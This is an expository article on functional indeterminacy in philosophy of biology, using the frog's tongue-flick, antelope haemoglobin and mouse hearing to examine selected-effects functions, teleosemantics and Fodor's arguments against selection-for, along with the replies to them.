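# Indeterminacy of what a trait was selected to do

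## What does it mean to say that a trait was selected to do something?

Functional indeterminacy is a problem in the philosophy of biology and the philosophy of mind. It arises when the facts about how natural selection shaped a trait fit several statements of what the trait is for. The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at a passing fly. Selection may have favoured the flick because it caught flies, because it caught small dark moving things, or because it got frogs fed, and all three seem true. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1980s, partly because they matter to biology and partly because they matter to a family of theories about the mind. On these theories, the meaning of an animal's inner signals depends on what its parts are for, so if the function of the frog's tongue flick is indeterminate, what its brain represents is indeterminate too.

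### Functions as selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. On the *selected-effects account*, a trait's function is the effect for which traits of its type were selected. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived to breed, and their offspring inherited the same kind of heart. The noise was a by-product that made no difference to which animals bred.

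Explaining a trait by its effects seems odd. If zebras have stripes because stripes keep biting flies away, then a result of having stripes seems to account for the stripes. The philosopher Justin Garson (2024) answers that selection makes such explanations possible without any effect coming before its cause. The stripes of past zebras deterred flies, so striped zebras outbred stripeless ones, which is part of the reason there are striped zebras today.

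Larry Wright had proposed a looser version in the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* includes a counterexample that Wright later conceded had force. A man grips a pole, the grip lets an electric current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. By Wright's formula, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Most later writers avoided this problem by explicitly including selection in their definitions.

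The much-quoted definition comes from Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*. The *proper function* of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors to pass on their genes, and thereby caused selection of the genes that build the part. The ancestors could pass on their genes through their own offspring or through relatives, and biologists call success at this *inclusive fitness*. Neander wrote "a/the proper function", which leaves open whether a trait has one function or several.

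Many versions of the account count only fairly recent selection, because a trait may no longer be for what it was once selected to do. An emu's wings, for example, descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but they are not for flying now. Recent selection need not produce anything new, since selection continues for as long as it weeds out new harmful mutations.

Some people think this account is wrong to rely on history. William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin. And if a species of lion came together by freak accident, with no ancestors, the lions' hearts would have no function on this account, even though they would pump as well as any others. Neander's reply was that the definition captures what modern biologists mean by the word, which need not match what Harvey meant. Ruth Millikan, who had reached a similar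 account in 1984, offered it as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", and intuitions about accidental lions carry little weight against a definition of that sort. Garson sides with Millikan. This disagreement hardly matters for the frog, because selected-effects theorists generally agree that functions are facts about the world, fixed by what happened to ancestors and not by anyone's interests or research goals. It would therefore be awkward for them if the facts fitted several functions at once and we had to choose among them.

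### Selection for and selection of

Any property that natural selection favours always comes with others, as the heart's pumping comes with thumping. Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), used a child's toy to distinguish the favoured property from those that accompany it. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that are large in the top disc and smaller further down. Balls of several sizes start at the top. After a good shake, the smallest balls lie at the bottom and the larger ones rest on the levels above.

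*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a version of the example with coloured balls, in which all the small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. The balls at the bottom are therefore all small and red. There has been selection *of* both small balls and red balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because size let the balls through the holes and colour had no effect on where they went.

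One can check this by asking what would have happened if a ball had had only one of the two properties. A large red ball would have stayed near the top, while a small ball of any other colour would have dropped. The same test works for hearts. A silent heart that pumped would have done its owner just as much good, and a heart that thumped without moving blood would have killed its owner. As Artiga explains, the test is a method for finding out which property was causally responsible. The causal fact it uncovers is what makes it true that selection was *for* smallness.

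### How a trait can fail

A heart in cardiac arrest is malfunctioning because it still has the function of pumping, even if it never pumps again. The selected-effects account can easily explain how a trait has a function it can't perform. Garson distinguishes a trait's function, which depends on its history, from its ability to perform that function, which depends on its present condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin but can't secrete any.

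Accounts that define function only by present facts have more trouble explaining malfunction. If a part's function is some portion of what the part is currently disposed to do, then a part that loses the disposition also loses the function, so it can't be failing to perform it. Some defenders of these accounts accept this and argue that biology doesn't need the concept of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way. Garson replies that much of medicine would make no sense if body parts could not literally malfunction.

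*Malfunction* here means a failure caused by a fault in the trait. A sound heart in an animal that has bled to death moves no blood, but it is not malfunctioning. Philosophers call functions "normative" because they set a standard that a trait can fall short of. Like an average, this standard implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

### From functions to content

Brains also get things wrong in a way that looks similar. You might see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Some state of your brain then stands for a cat, though no cat is there. The state's *content* is what it stands for, and this content determines when the state is correct or mistaken.

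It is hard to explain where a brain state's content comes from while leaving room for mistakes. Suppose a brain state stands for whatever causes it. If crumpled paper triggers the state that cats normally trigger in you, then that state stands for cats or crumpled paper, and you have made no mistake. The same goes for anything else that might fool you.

*Teleosemantics*, the family of theories that derive content from biological functions, avoids this problem by using the standard that functions supply. In Artiga's version, an inner state R represents a situation S if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing R when S obtains. The mechanism has that function if selection favoured it because it produced R when S obtained. Other versions appeal instead to the mechanisms that respond to R. A mistake is then a case in which R occurs without S, much as cardiac arrest is a case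 in which a heart does not pump.

The link between R and S can be weak. All that Artiga asks of the correlation is that S be more probable given R than it is otherwise:

P(S | R) > P(S)

An animal that bolts at every rustle may be wrong nine times out of ten and still have an inner alarm that represents a predator, provided that bolting in the tenth case kept its ancestors alive. The second condition is that S must affect the animal's fitness, since otherwise selection would have had nothing to act on.

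On this approach, content can be no more definite than the functions it is based on, unless the theory adds something to narrow it down. The functions must also not depend on minds, because if an observer's purposes determined what a mechanism was for, the theory would be using thought to explain thought.

### The frog

Much of what philosophers say about frogs goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), which opens with general remarks on how frogs hunt. A frog will starve surrounded by food if the food does not move. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and a dangled bit of meat is enough to fool it. The paper gives no counts or trials to support these remarks, and its experiments were about the eye.

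The team recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve in leopard frogs. They placed a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye and used magnets to move small shapes over its inner surface. The fibres fell into four main groups, each sensitive to a different feature of the scene. Fibres in the best-known group responded to small dark objects with a curved edge, especially ones that moved in jerks. They did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark shape or to a change in the lighting, and they barely responded to objects paler than the background.

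In one test, Lettvin and colleagues used a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph in front of the eye produced no response. Moving a fly-sized object across it produced an excellent response, but the response disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". A few years earlier, Horace Barlow had described a different set of cells in the frog's retina as acting like "fly detectors".

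None of this depends on the object being a bug. A magnet with a dark disc on it also worked. So when a small dark pellet passes a frog at the right distance and speed, the frog catches it with its tongue and swallows it, as it would a fly.

The frog that snaps at a pellet is not broken, since its eyes, brain and tongue are all working as they did in its ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a frog with damage to the right part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and anyone would call that a malfunction. Whether the frog with the pellet is making a mistake depends on what the signal in its brain stands for. The signal is false if it stands for a fly, but if it stands for a small dark moving thing, it is true and the frog has merely been unlucky in its surroundings.

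### What the example leaves out

The frog in this debate is partly fictional. Colin Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies* (2001), calls it a "fairy tale animal". Artiga assumes that frogs prey only on flies and admits in a footnote that this is false. Real frogs can also see some stationary objects. *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates*, a 2015 review, describes a second visual pathway that guides them around barriers. According to the Museum at Texas Tech University's *How Do Predators Detect Their Prey*, the snap appears without practice as soon as a tadpole has become a frog. The obvious place to look for its function is therefore natural selection rather than learning, although experimenters can train the behaviour afterwards.

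"Small, dark and moving" is a simplification as well. The best evidence comes from experiments on toads, which Ewert summarises in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. A black stripe that moves lengthwise, like a worm, makes a toad turn and snap. The same stripe moving crosswise does not, and in one recording the toad sat as if frozen. The prey that fit this rule include beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. Ewert's group found that some cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, match the toad's preference, while cells in the retina do not. When they destroyed a neighbouring area that normally inhibits those tectal cells, the toad no longer told the two stripes apart. Water frogs show the preference most weakly, so the philosophers' description is less wrong for some species than for others.

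These corrections change the wording of the example but don't remove the puzzle. A careful writer would replace "catching flies", the phrase most affected, with "catching small prey animals", and "small, dark and moving" with a longer description of shape and motion. But a strip of black card, which is not food, can fit the longer description too. This is presumably why people still use the simple frog example.

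### Three statements of what the snap is for

The snap could be for catching flies, for catching small dark moving things, or for getting food. In the ordinary case it does all three, but in other cases it may do only some of them.

| What the frog snaps up | For catching flies | For catching small dark moving things | For getting food |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Success | Success | Success |
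| A small dark beetle, good to eat | Failure | Success | Success |
| A pellet | Failure | Success | Failure |
| A fly with no food value | Success | Success | Failure |

Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were flies often enough for snapping at them to provide food. An ancestral frog that snapped up a fly caught a small dark moving thing, caught a fly and got food, all with one movement of the tongue, and it left more descendants than a frog that sat still. Lettvin and colleagues, who were not doing philosophy, used much the same descriptions without apparent difficulty. They wrote that any small moving object can fool a frog, described fibres that perceive bugs, and said the purpose of the frog's visual system is "to get him food".

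## In what ways can a selection history leave the function open?

The frog is a slightly misleading example, because it illustrates several different difficulties at once and people have often run them together. It helps to slow the snap down. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides an ancestral frog's successful catch into eight steps, roughly as follows:

1. A dark speck passes in front of the frog.
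2. The speck casts an image on the frog's retina.
3. The nervous system responds to the image with an inner signal.
4. The signal makes the frog turn and shoot out its tongue.
5. The tongue meets the speck in flight.
6. The frog swallows the speck.
7. The speck is an insect.
8. The frog digests it and is more likely to survive and breed.

All eight steps help explain why frogs still have the mechanism. Step 7 differs from the others because it is a fact about the speck that was true all along, not a further event, and it raises the question of which of the speck's properties mattered. The steps after the signal form a chain of effects, any of which might be what the mechanism is for, and the steps before it form a chain of causes, any of which might be what the signal stands for. Whichever step one picks, one must still decide how broadly to describe it, because the insect is also a fly,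 an animal and a meal.

### Properties that go together

Two properties are *co-extensive* in an environment if they belong to exactly the same things there. Suppose that in the frog's ancestral habitat, every fly was small, dark and moving, and nothing else was. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have got a frog the same meals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection therefore leaves open whether the frog's detector is for flies or for small dark moving things.

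Perfect overlap is unrealistic, but some arithmetic shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on it. Imagine that 100 small dark moving things pass a frog, and that 90 are flies and 10 are pellets. (Nobody was flicking pellets at ancestral frogs, so "pellet" here can mean any inedible speck, such as a drifting seed.) A fly is worth 10 units of energy and each snap costs 1. The frog can't tell flies from pellets, so it snaps at everything and nets

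(90 × 10) − (100 × 1) = 800

If its target is flies, it has made 90 hits, with a net gain of 9 units each, and 10 false alarms, with a loss of 1 unit each from the wasted snap. The total is 810 − 10 = 800. If its target is small dark moving things, it has made 100 hits and no false alarms. Some of those hits are pellets, so the average net gain per hit is only 8 units, and the total is 100 × 8 = 800.

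A frog that could skip the pellets would do better, snapping 90 times and netting 900 − 90 = 810. If such frogs had lived alongside the others, and their sharper eyesight had taken less than 10 units, they would have tended to leave more descendants, and frogs today might ignore pellets. If the eyesight had taken 15 units, they would have netted 795 and done worse than the others. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) describes a similar competition among toads whose prey-detecting cells respond to slightly different shapes. The toad with the most accurate cells need not win, because accuracy takes a lot of resources. The winner is the toad whose cells fire in the presence of prey often enough to make snapping worthwhile, without using too many resources.

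In both cases, selection works on a difference between animals. The frog that nets 810 and the frog that nets 800 behave differently when a pellet goes by, so one can outbreed the other. But in this example, "the frog that catches flies" and "the frog that catches small dark moving things" describe the same frog, so selection can't favor one over the other. Past competition between variants can narrow the possibilities a little. If some frogs once lunged at large objects too, and they did worse, then size made a difference. But if no frog ever treated flies and pellets differently, comparing frogs can't show which of the two descriptions is right.

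Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, gives a formal version of this result. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism in its brain that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and only then. When the mechanism is on, Democritus grabs the thing and eats it. Most orange round things in its surroundings are peaches, which are good for it. To find out what the mechanism gains its owner by indicating some property F, Martínez defines its *fitness contribution*:

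FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on | F) × w(on | F) + P(off | F) × w(off | F)] + P(not F) × [P(on | not F) × w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) × w(off | not F)]

P(F) is the probability that F is present, and each w is the fitness value to the creature of the mechanism being on or off in the given circumstances. The formula weights hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections by how often each happens. Martínez shows that FC(peach) = FC(orange round thing).

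The frog's numbers fit the same formula. The moments when nothing passes and the frog sits still add nothing under either description, so they can be left out. The frog always snaps, so the "off" terms are zero. For flies, the sum is (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × −1) = 8 units per encounter, and for small dark moving things it is 1 × 8 = 8. The two descriptions differ only in how they label the ten snaps at pellets, which are false alarms under the first and hits under the second. The one-unit loss from each of these snaps is therefore counted under false alarms in the first sum and under hits in the second.

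This result holds because an average doesn't depend on how the cases are sorted before averaging. The totals would match even if one sorted the frog's snaps by day of the week. Martínez rules out days of the week by also requiring that the mechanism's being on makes F more likely, and not by coincidence. But peaches, orange round things, food and indefinitely many other properties all meet that requirement, so neither the total benefit nor the correlation picks out one of them. Something else still might, because the formula only adds up benefits and leaves out which properties caused them.

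A selection history also fits invented properties that no biologist would consider. Ancestral frogs never met a flying pig, so "fly or flying pig" fits their history as well as "fly" does. In Bergman's more elaborate case, the target is an insect before some future date and a pellet after it. After that date, the pellet helps the frog because a researcher rewards the frog with food for swallowing it. These examples derive from Nelson Goodman's "grue", a made-up colour that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Any evidence gathered before that date that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, sets such cases aside because every theory has to separate natural properties from contrived ones, and it would be unfair to demand a solution from theories of content in particular.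 This seems right, and it makes "fly or pellet" a much weaker objection than "small dark moving thing", which is an ordinary property that the frog's eye does respond to.

### A chain of effects

Karen Neander's best-known example of indeterminacy concerns an antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rather than inner signals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gene changes the haemoglobin's shape so that it takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. The antelope is then better nourished, resists disease better, has more vigour for escaping predators and attracts more mates, which makes it more likely to survive and reproduce.

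Any of these effects could be the function of the altered haemoglobin, since none is a by-product like the thumping of the heart. Taking up more oxygen would not have brought the antelope richer pasture if it had kept grazing in the same place, and richer pasture would not have spread the gene if it had not improved the antelope's health. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, so if a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for, the function is the whole series.

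The frog's detector also has a series of effects. It responds to small dark moving things, which helps the frog catch them, which nourishes the frog, which helps it survive and breed. The difficulty of choosing among these effects would remain even if being small and dark overlapped only loosely with being nutritious. In a habitat full of inedible specks and pale, edible grubs, for example, the chain of effects would be the same.

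In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson use the heart to explain how the links fit together. By pumping, the heart circulates the blood, which supplies the cells with nutrients and so keeps the animal alive. They borrow the word "concertina" for such a series because it can be folded up or drawn out. Each later effect requires help from more parts of the body. The heart can pump more or less by itself, but it can't circulate blood without vessels or deliver oxygen without working lungs.

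The choice of link therefore affects which organ is at fault. In another of Neander's examples, a female mammal is infertile because her Fallopian tubes are blocked. If the function of every part of the reproductive system is to bring about pregnancy, then her ovaries are failing too. Biologists don't talk this way, and operating on her ovaries wouldn't restore her fertility.

A trait can have more than one function without its functions being indeterminate. A turtle uses its hind legs to walk and to dig, and one might say that they are for both, but it can do one without the other. The antelope's haemoglobin does one thing that has a string of consequences, and it is unclear how many of them belong in the function.

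### A chain of causes

A heart has a chain of effects without detecting anything, but a chain of causes leaves the function open only for parts that respond to something. When a fly passes a frog, light bounces off the fly and forms an image on the retina, and activity in the optic nerve then leads to the signal in the brain. The signal depends on the fly and on everything in between.

Artiga discusses this with dragonflies. Certain neurons in a dragonfly stay silent until a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction through the right part of its view. When they fire, the dragonfly swerves to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. For simplicity, Artiga assumes that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. It is natural to say that selection favoured these neurons because they fired when there was a mosquito about, but one can also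 say it favoured them because they fired when a certain pattern of light struck the eye, given that mosquitoes caused enough of those patterns. The same point applies to Martínez's sums. If one sorted the frog's snaps by the image on its retina instead of by what was in front of it, the total would still be 800.

Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the selected-effects account seems to allow a toad's visual signal to stand for an image on the toad's own retina, though few people believe that it does. The toad's visual system has the function of making certain cells fire in response to worms. It also has the function of making them fire in response to worm-shaped images on the retina, since it responded to worms by responding to those images. The problem with the second description is that it leaves very little room for error. A strip of card can produce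 the same image as a worm, and the signal would then be correct. The signal would be wrong only if something failed between the toad's eye and those cells.

### Levels of generality

*Internal perspectivalism* (Winning 2020) describes mice whose main predator is a kind of hawk. The hawks make a distinctive sound, and over many generations the mice's hearing becomes especially sensitive to the band of frequencies that dominates it. Hearing other noises does the mice almost no good. Then a mutation makes some of the hawks nearly silent in that band. One of these hawks approaches a mouse, and the mouse doesn't hear it.

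Winning lists five candidates for what selection favoured the mouse's hearing for, and whether the hearing is malfunctioning depends on which one we choose. If it is for detecting sounds in general, or for detecting predators that are noisy in the relevant band, it is working properly. If it is for detecting hawks, or for detecting predators, then in Winning's view it is malfunctioning. If it is for detecting noisy hawks, there again seems to be no failure. All five fit the selection history. We may favour one of them, but Winning argues that we would then be using our intuitions to decide what the theory was supposed to decide.

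Calling the mouse's ears malfunctioning seems too strong, because they are in the same condition as its ancestors' ears and it is the hawk that has changed. If the ears have failed, they have failed as a healthy heart does in an animal that has bled to death. The puzzle remains, though, because the descriptions of their function still disagree about whether they have failed at all.

Winning takes the name "generality problem" from a dispute about knowledge. According to one theory, a belief is justified if a reliable type of process produced it. Suppose you look out of the window on a foggy night and believe you see a friend walking under a street light. The process that produced your belief belongs to several types, including seeing at night, seeing something in a well-lit place, and seeing through fog. Some of these types are more reliable than others, so whether the belief counts as justified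 depends on which type one chooses. Winning thinks a theory of function with the same defect is worse than one that is merely inexact, because it gives us no way to know whether we are even close to the right answer.

The mouse's problem differs from the antelope's, at least for some of the descriptions. Getting to higher ground is a separate event that comes after taking up oxygen, whereas a mouse that has detected a hawk has already detected a predator, because the hawk is one. Winning concludes that a rule for choosing among links in a chain won't help with the mice. That is convincing for hawks and predators, but less so for noises and hawks, since a mouse does seem to detect hawks *by* detecting the noise they make. Winning's own solution, which appeals to the standards that an organism's internal controls enforce, is meant to cover all such cases.

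Asking what would have happened if the details had been different narrows down the function, but this reasoning has no obvious stopping place. A noisy pigeon would not have been worth fleeing, a silent hawk would have gone unheard, and a noisy falcon would have been worth hearing even though it isn't a hawk. This suggests that the target was "predators that are noisy in the relevant band". But the mouse also needed somewhere to hide and a hawk that was still far enough away, so the same reasoning would add those conditions too. Martínez calls a closely related difficulty the *output problem*. Democritus benefits from a peach only if it is nutritious, free of poison and not too close to a predator. If we build every such condition into the target, it becomes something like "whatever is good for Democritus", and nothing that turns out badly can have been the target.

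### Horizontal and vertical

Artiga divides these difficulties into two kinds. *Horizontal* indeterminacy is about which of the many states of affairs on the causal path to a signal is the one it stands for, for example the fly, the reflected light or the image on the retina. *Vertical* indeterminacy is about which property matters within a single state of affairs, such as being a mosquito, being small or being nutritious. Garson explains the contrast using a toad's signal. People who argue about whether the signal means a worm, a snack or a small thing of a certain shape agree that it is about the object in front of the toad, but disagree about which property it attributes to that object. The horizontal question is why the signal is about that object at all.

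The chain of causes is therefore horizontal, while co-extensive properties and most levels of generality are vertical. "Hawk" and "predator", for example, apply to the same animal, although "sounds in general" describes the noise an animal makes rather than the animal itself.

The chain of effects doesn't fit neatly under either label. Artiga defines horizontal indeterminacy by the causes of a signal, and the antelope's richer pasture is an effect of something that isn't a signal. Both labels are also for indeterminacy of content, whereas Neander's antelope shows that functions can be indeterminate where there is no content. When a chain of effects does involve a signal, it tends to produce vertical indeterminacy. The frog's tongue goes out because the fly is small, dark and moving, and the frog gets fed because the fly is nutritious, so different links in the chain depend on different properties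 of the same fly.

Philosophers sometimes disagree about whether a case is horizontal or vertical. Peter Schulte imagined insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap only at red ones because toads need potassium. The toad's signal might mean "red speck" or "potassium-rich snack". Schulte treated this as a version of the horizontal problem, with the redness as the more immediate cause and the potassium as the more remote one. Garson objects that the problem is vertical, because there is only one object, the insect, and the question is which of its properties the toad represents.

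Martínez doubts that the distinctions go very deep. He places the candidates on a single scale, from what the mechanism can most easily detect, such as shadows on the retina, to what most benefits its owner. He thinks all the difficulties arise because selection depends on the overall contribution to fitness, and many combinations of accuracy and benefit add up to the same contribution. He is right that different combinations can give the same total, but it still seems reasonable to keep the problems apart, because a proposal can deal with one and leave another untouched. Artiga thinks, for instance, that we can exclude patterns of light by looking at what the mechanism *using* the signal needed to succeed, but that this does not help us decide between a small mosquito and a nutritious one.

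### Success, mistake or malfunction

The descriptions also lead to different verdicts on particular frogs. In the table below, a *mistake* is a failure by a frog that is working properly, as opposed to a malfunction. All the frogs are hungry, and the flies are within reach and good to eat.

| What happens | For catching flies | For catching small dark moving things | For getting food |
|---|---|---|---|
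| A healthy frog swallows a pellet | Mistake | Success | Mistake |
| A healthy frog ignores a fly that is sitting still | Mistake | Success | Mistake |
| A frog with a damaged visual system ignores a fly that moves past it | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |

The damaged frog doesn't help us choose between the descriptions, because a passing fly is a fly, a small dark moving thing and food. The healthy frogs are more useful. The fly that sits still resembles the silent hawk, in that the important thing is present but the sign the animal relies on is missing. Under "small dark moving things", the frog is right to leave the fly alone, even if it starves as a result. The other two verdicts in that row are open to a minor objection, since a mechanism for catching flies doesn't have to catch every fly. Still, ignoring a fly within reach is at least a missed opportunity if the mechanism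 is for catching flies, but not if it is for catching small dark moving things.

Fagerberg and Garson argue that a healthy trait never fails to perform its function, so they would object to the word "mistake" throughout the table if it means such a failure. When a healthy trait seems to fail because of its surroundings, they think we have either attributed to it a function that belongs to some larger system or confused its function with a benefit that usually follows. If they are right, the pellet is evidence against two of the three columns.

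## Does separating causes from by-products settle the function?

Every heart that pumps also thumps, but hearts are for pumping, because only the pumping kept animals alive. In the frog's habitat, flies were usually also small, dark, moving things. Perhaps only one of these properties helped frogs survive, and the other merely accompanied it, as thumping accompanies pumping. If so, Sober's distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" would settle what the frog's snap is for.

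### Fodor's argument and the causal reply

In 1990 Fodor argued that the history of selection could not settle it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. It was adaptive for ancestral frogs to snap at flies.
2. In their habitat, all flies were small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things were flies.
3. So a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark moving things would have made the same snaps and eaten the same meals.
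4. So it was exactly as adaptive to snap at small dark moving things as to snap at flies.
5. What a mechanism is for depends on what it was adaptive for the mechanism to do.
6. So the frog's mechanism is no more for detecting flies than for detecting small dark moving things.

We could still choose one description of the function, but in a teleosemantic theory the content of the frog's signal can't depend on our choice. Fodor once devised a teleosemantic theory himself and quickly gave it up.

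Kim Sterelny and Ruth Millikan replied in the early 1990s that functions depend on what selection was *for*, which is a question about causes. This amounts to rejecting step 5. If the argument worked, it would also prove that hearts are as much for thumping as for pumping. Two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause, and most philosophers have accepted this much.

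The reply helps with the frog only if one of the frog's two properties made no difference, just as the heart's thumping made none. But Fodor later rejected the reply even for hearts.

### Properties that nothing could separate

In 1996 Fodor turned to properties that can't occur separately. A closed figure with three straight sides must have three angles. He also assumed, for the sake of example, that the laws of nature guarantee that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. People can think of a figure as three-sided without thinking of it as three-angled. But no animal could have gained more by responding to three-sided figures than by responding to three-angled ones, so Fodor concluded that a history of selection is too coarse to explain the difference between the two thoughts.

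The Stanford Encyclopedia answers by comparing the causal powers of the paired properties. Having a heart and having a kidney have different powers. A parasite that feeds on kidneys would get nothing from a heart, so selection could favour parasites that sense kidneys even if no creature ever had one organ without the other. Three-sidedness and three-angledness arguably have the same powers, which on some theories of properties makes them a single property with two names. The difference would then lie in how we think of the property, using either the idea of a side or the idea of an angle.

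The frog's case doesn't depend on this way of counting properties, which not everyone accepts. A speck's darkness affects the frog's eye and its nutritional value affects the frog's gut, so the two properties have different effects.

### Is there any such thing as selection for?

The attack became much broader in 2008, when Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, concluded that there is very likely no such thing as selection for a trait. He began with a point of logic. If you select elephants, and elephants live in Africa, then you have selected things that live in Africa. But if you select elephants for their big ears, it doesn't follow that you have selected them for living in Africa, even if the big-eared animals and the African animals are exactly the same ones. (Philosophers call a phrase like "selected for" *intensional*, meaning that swapping one description for another that fits the same things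 can turn a truth into a falsehood.)

According to Fodor, the difference between the ears and the address depends on what would have happened if one had occurred without the other, and something has to make such claims true. He could think of only two candidates. One is the intention of whoever does the selecting. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for market value, not for roots, because she has money in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, so this candidate can't help with frogs.

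The other candidate is a law of nature about which traits win out over which others. Fodor doubted that such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on nearly everything else about the creature and its surroundings. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from potential mates. Being large is no better in general than being small, since there are many creatures of both sorts. Small mammals may have outlasted the dinosaurs because they were small, or because they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures. Fodor thought either explanation could be made plausible, depending on what one supposed would have happened without the meteor.

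He thought biologists could still explain traits the way historians explain battles. Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for his cavalry, although no law connects mud with defeat.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, in 2010. If there is no selection for anything, the selected-effects account has a worse problem than the frog case, because it would then imply that hearts aren't for pumping either.

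### The replies to Fodor

Sober (2010) replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that selection for a trait is simply the trait causing organisms to reproduce more successfully. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that one can find out whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy by trying each without the other. Biologists use the same method on organisms. If two genes always occur together in a wild population, they can disable each one separately and then both in the laboratory, and see which affects survival and reproduction. Sober saw no reason why this method would work for whisky but not for genes.

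He also denied that laws have to ignore circumstances. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there is still a law of gravity. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered this and other criticisms in *What Darwin Got Wrong: Update for the paperback edition*. They pointed out that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, however many objects there are. A law of selection would need a separate place for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, which would make it complicated in a way that the law of gravity isn't.

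This is a reasonable reply about gravity, but Sober had a better example, from the biologist R. A. Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females average three. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, parents who produce only daughters will tend to have more grandchildren than parents who produce only sons. So whenever males are in the majority, there is selection for producing daughters. This generalization refers to no particular kind of creature or habitat. It is true of any population that meets the conditions, and would have been true of populations that never existed.

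Sober thinks that models like Fisher's, carefully stated, are mathematical truths, which some people would refuse to call laws of nature. He argues that this disagreement doesn't matter. If laws can be mathematical, then there are laws of selection. If they can't, then Fodor was wrong to think that only a law or a mind can support claims about what would have happened.

The Waterloo example also seems to count against Fodor. If mud can cause a defeat without a law about mud, then pumping can cause hearts to spread without a law about hearts. Sober doesn't commit himself on whether causes always require laws, but the selected-effects account needs only the particular causal fact. The *Update* comes close to granting this. It accepts that white polar bears did better because they were harder to see in the snow, and calls such explanations "natural history". It says we lack a general theory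 of what all such cases have in common. Such a theory would be useful, but the function of a polar bear's fur doesn't depend on one.

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, who criticised Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's book in the *Boston Review*, took it to claim that when two traits occur together, there is no fact about which of them causes animals to reproduce more. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called this claim preposterous and said they had never made it. They said that there is such a fact and that scientists can discover it. They argued instead that *natural selection* can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it, because it can't run experiments or look inside an animal. It can only respond to correlations between traits and reproductive success.

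If that was the argument, it rests on a strange demand that something distinguish a cause from what accompanies it before the cause can have its effect. Whisky makes people drunk without anything having to distinguish it from the ice, and the heart's pumping kept animals alive without anything having to distinguish it from the thumping. Sober makes a related point about their further demand for a mechanism that leads from a trait's causing reproductive success to there being selection for it. He says these are the same thing, so no mechanism is needed to connect them.

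Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that if a trait's function is the same thing as what it was selected for, then neither can explain the other, just as John's being unmarried doesn't explain his being a bachelor. They are right about that, but the selected-effects account explains why there are hearts now by what hearts did for past animals, and these are different facts.

So the distinction between causes and by-products seems to survive Fodor's attack.

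### What would have evolved instead?

Many philosophers have tried to apply the distinction to the frog by imagining cases in which flies and black dots did not occur together. Artiga sets out the reasoning as follows. If the black dots in the frog's habitat had been pellets, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism that responded to red triangles. The mechanism must therefore be for detecting flies, and responding to black dots is merely how it does so. Sterelny reached this conclusion in 1990.

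Millikan and Shapiro used the same kind of reasoning and got a different answer. They argued that if frogs had been unable to live on flies, selection would have given them a comparable detector for whatever they could live on. Frogs track flies only because flies are food, so on this view the mechanism is for detecting food. Sterelny stops at flies and they continue to food, but the test doesn't seem to provide a reason for stopping at either point.

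Shapiro had another reason for preferring food. In *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992), he argued that an inner state counts as the solution to a problem posed by selection only under some descriptions. Otherwise, foraging theory, which studies how animals should spend time and energy finding food, could not make its generalisations. A frog solves a problem by catching food, but not necessarily by catching a black dot.

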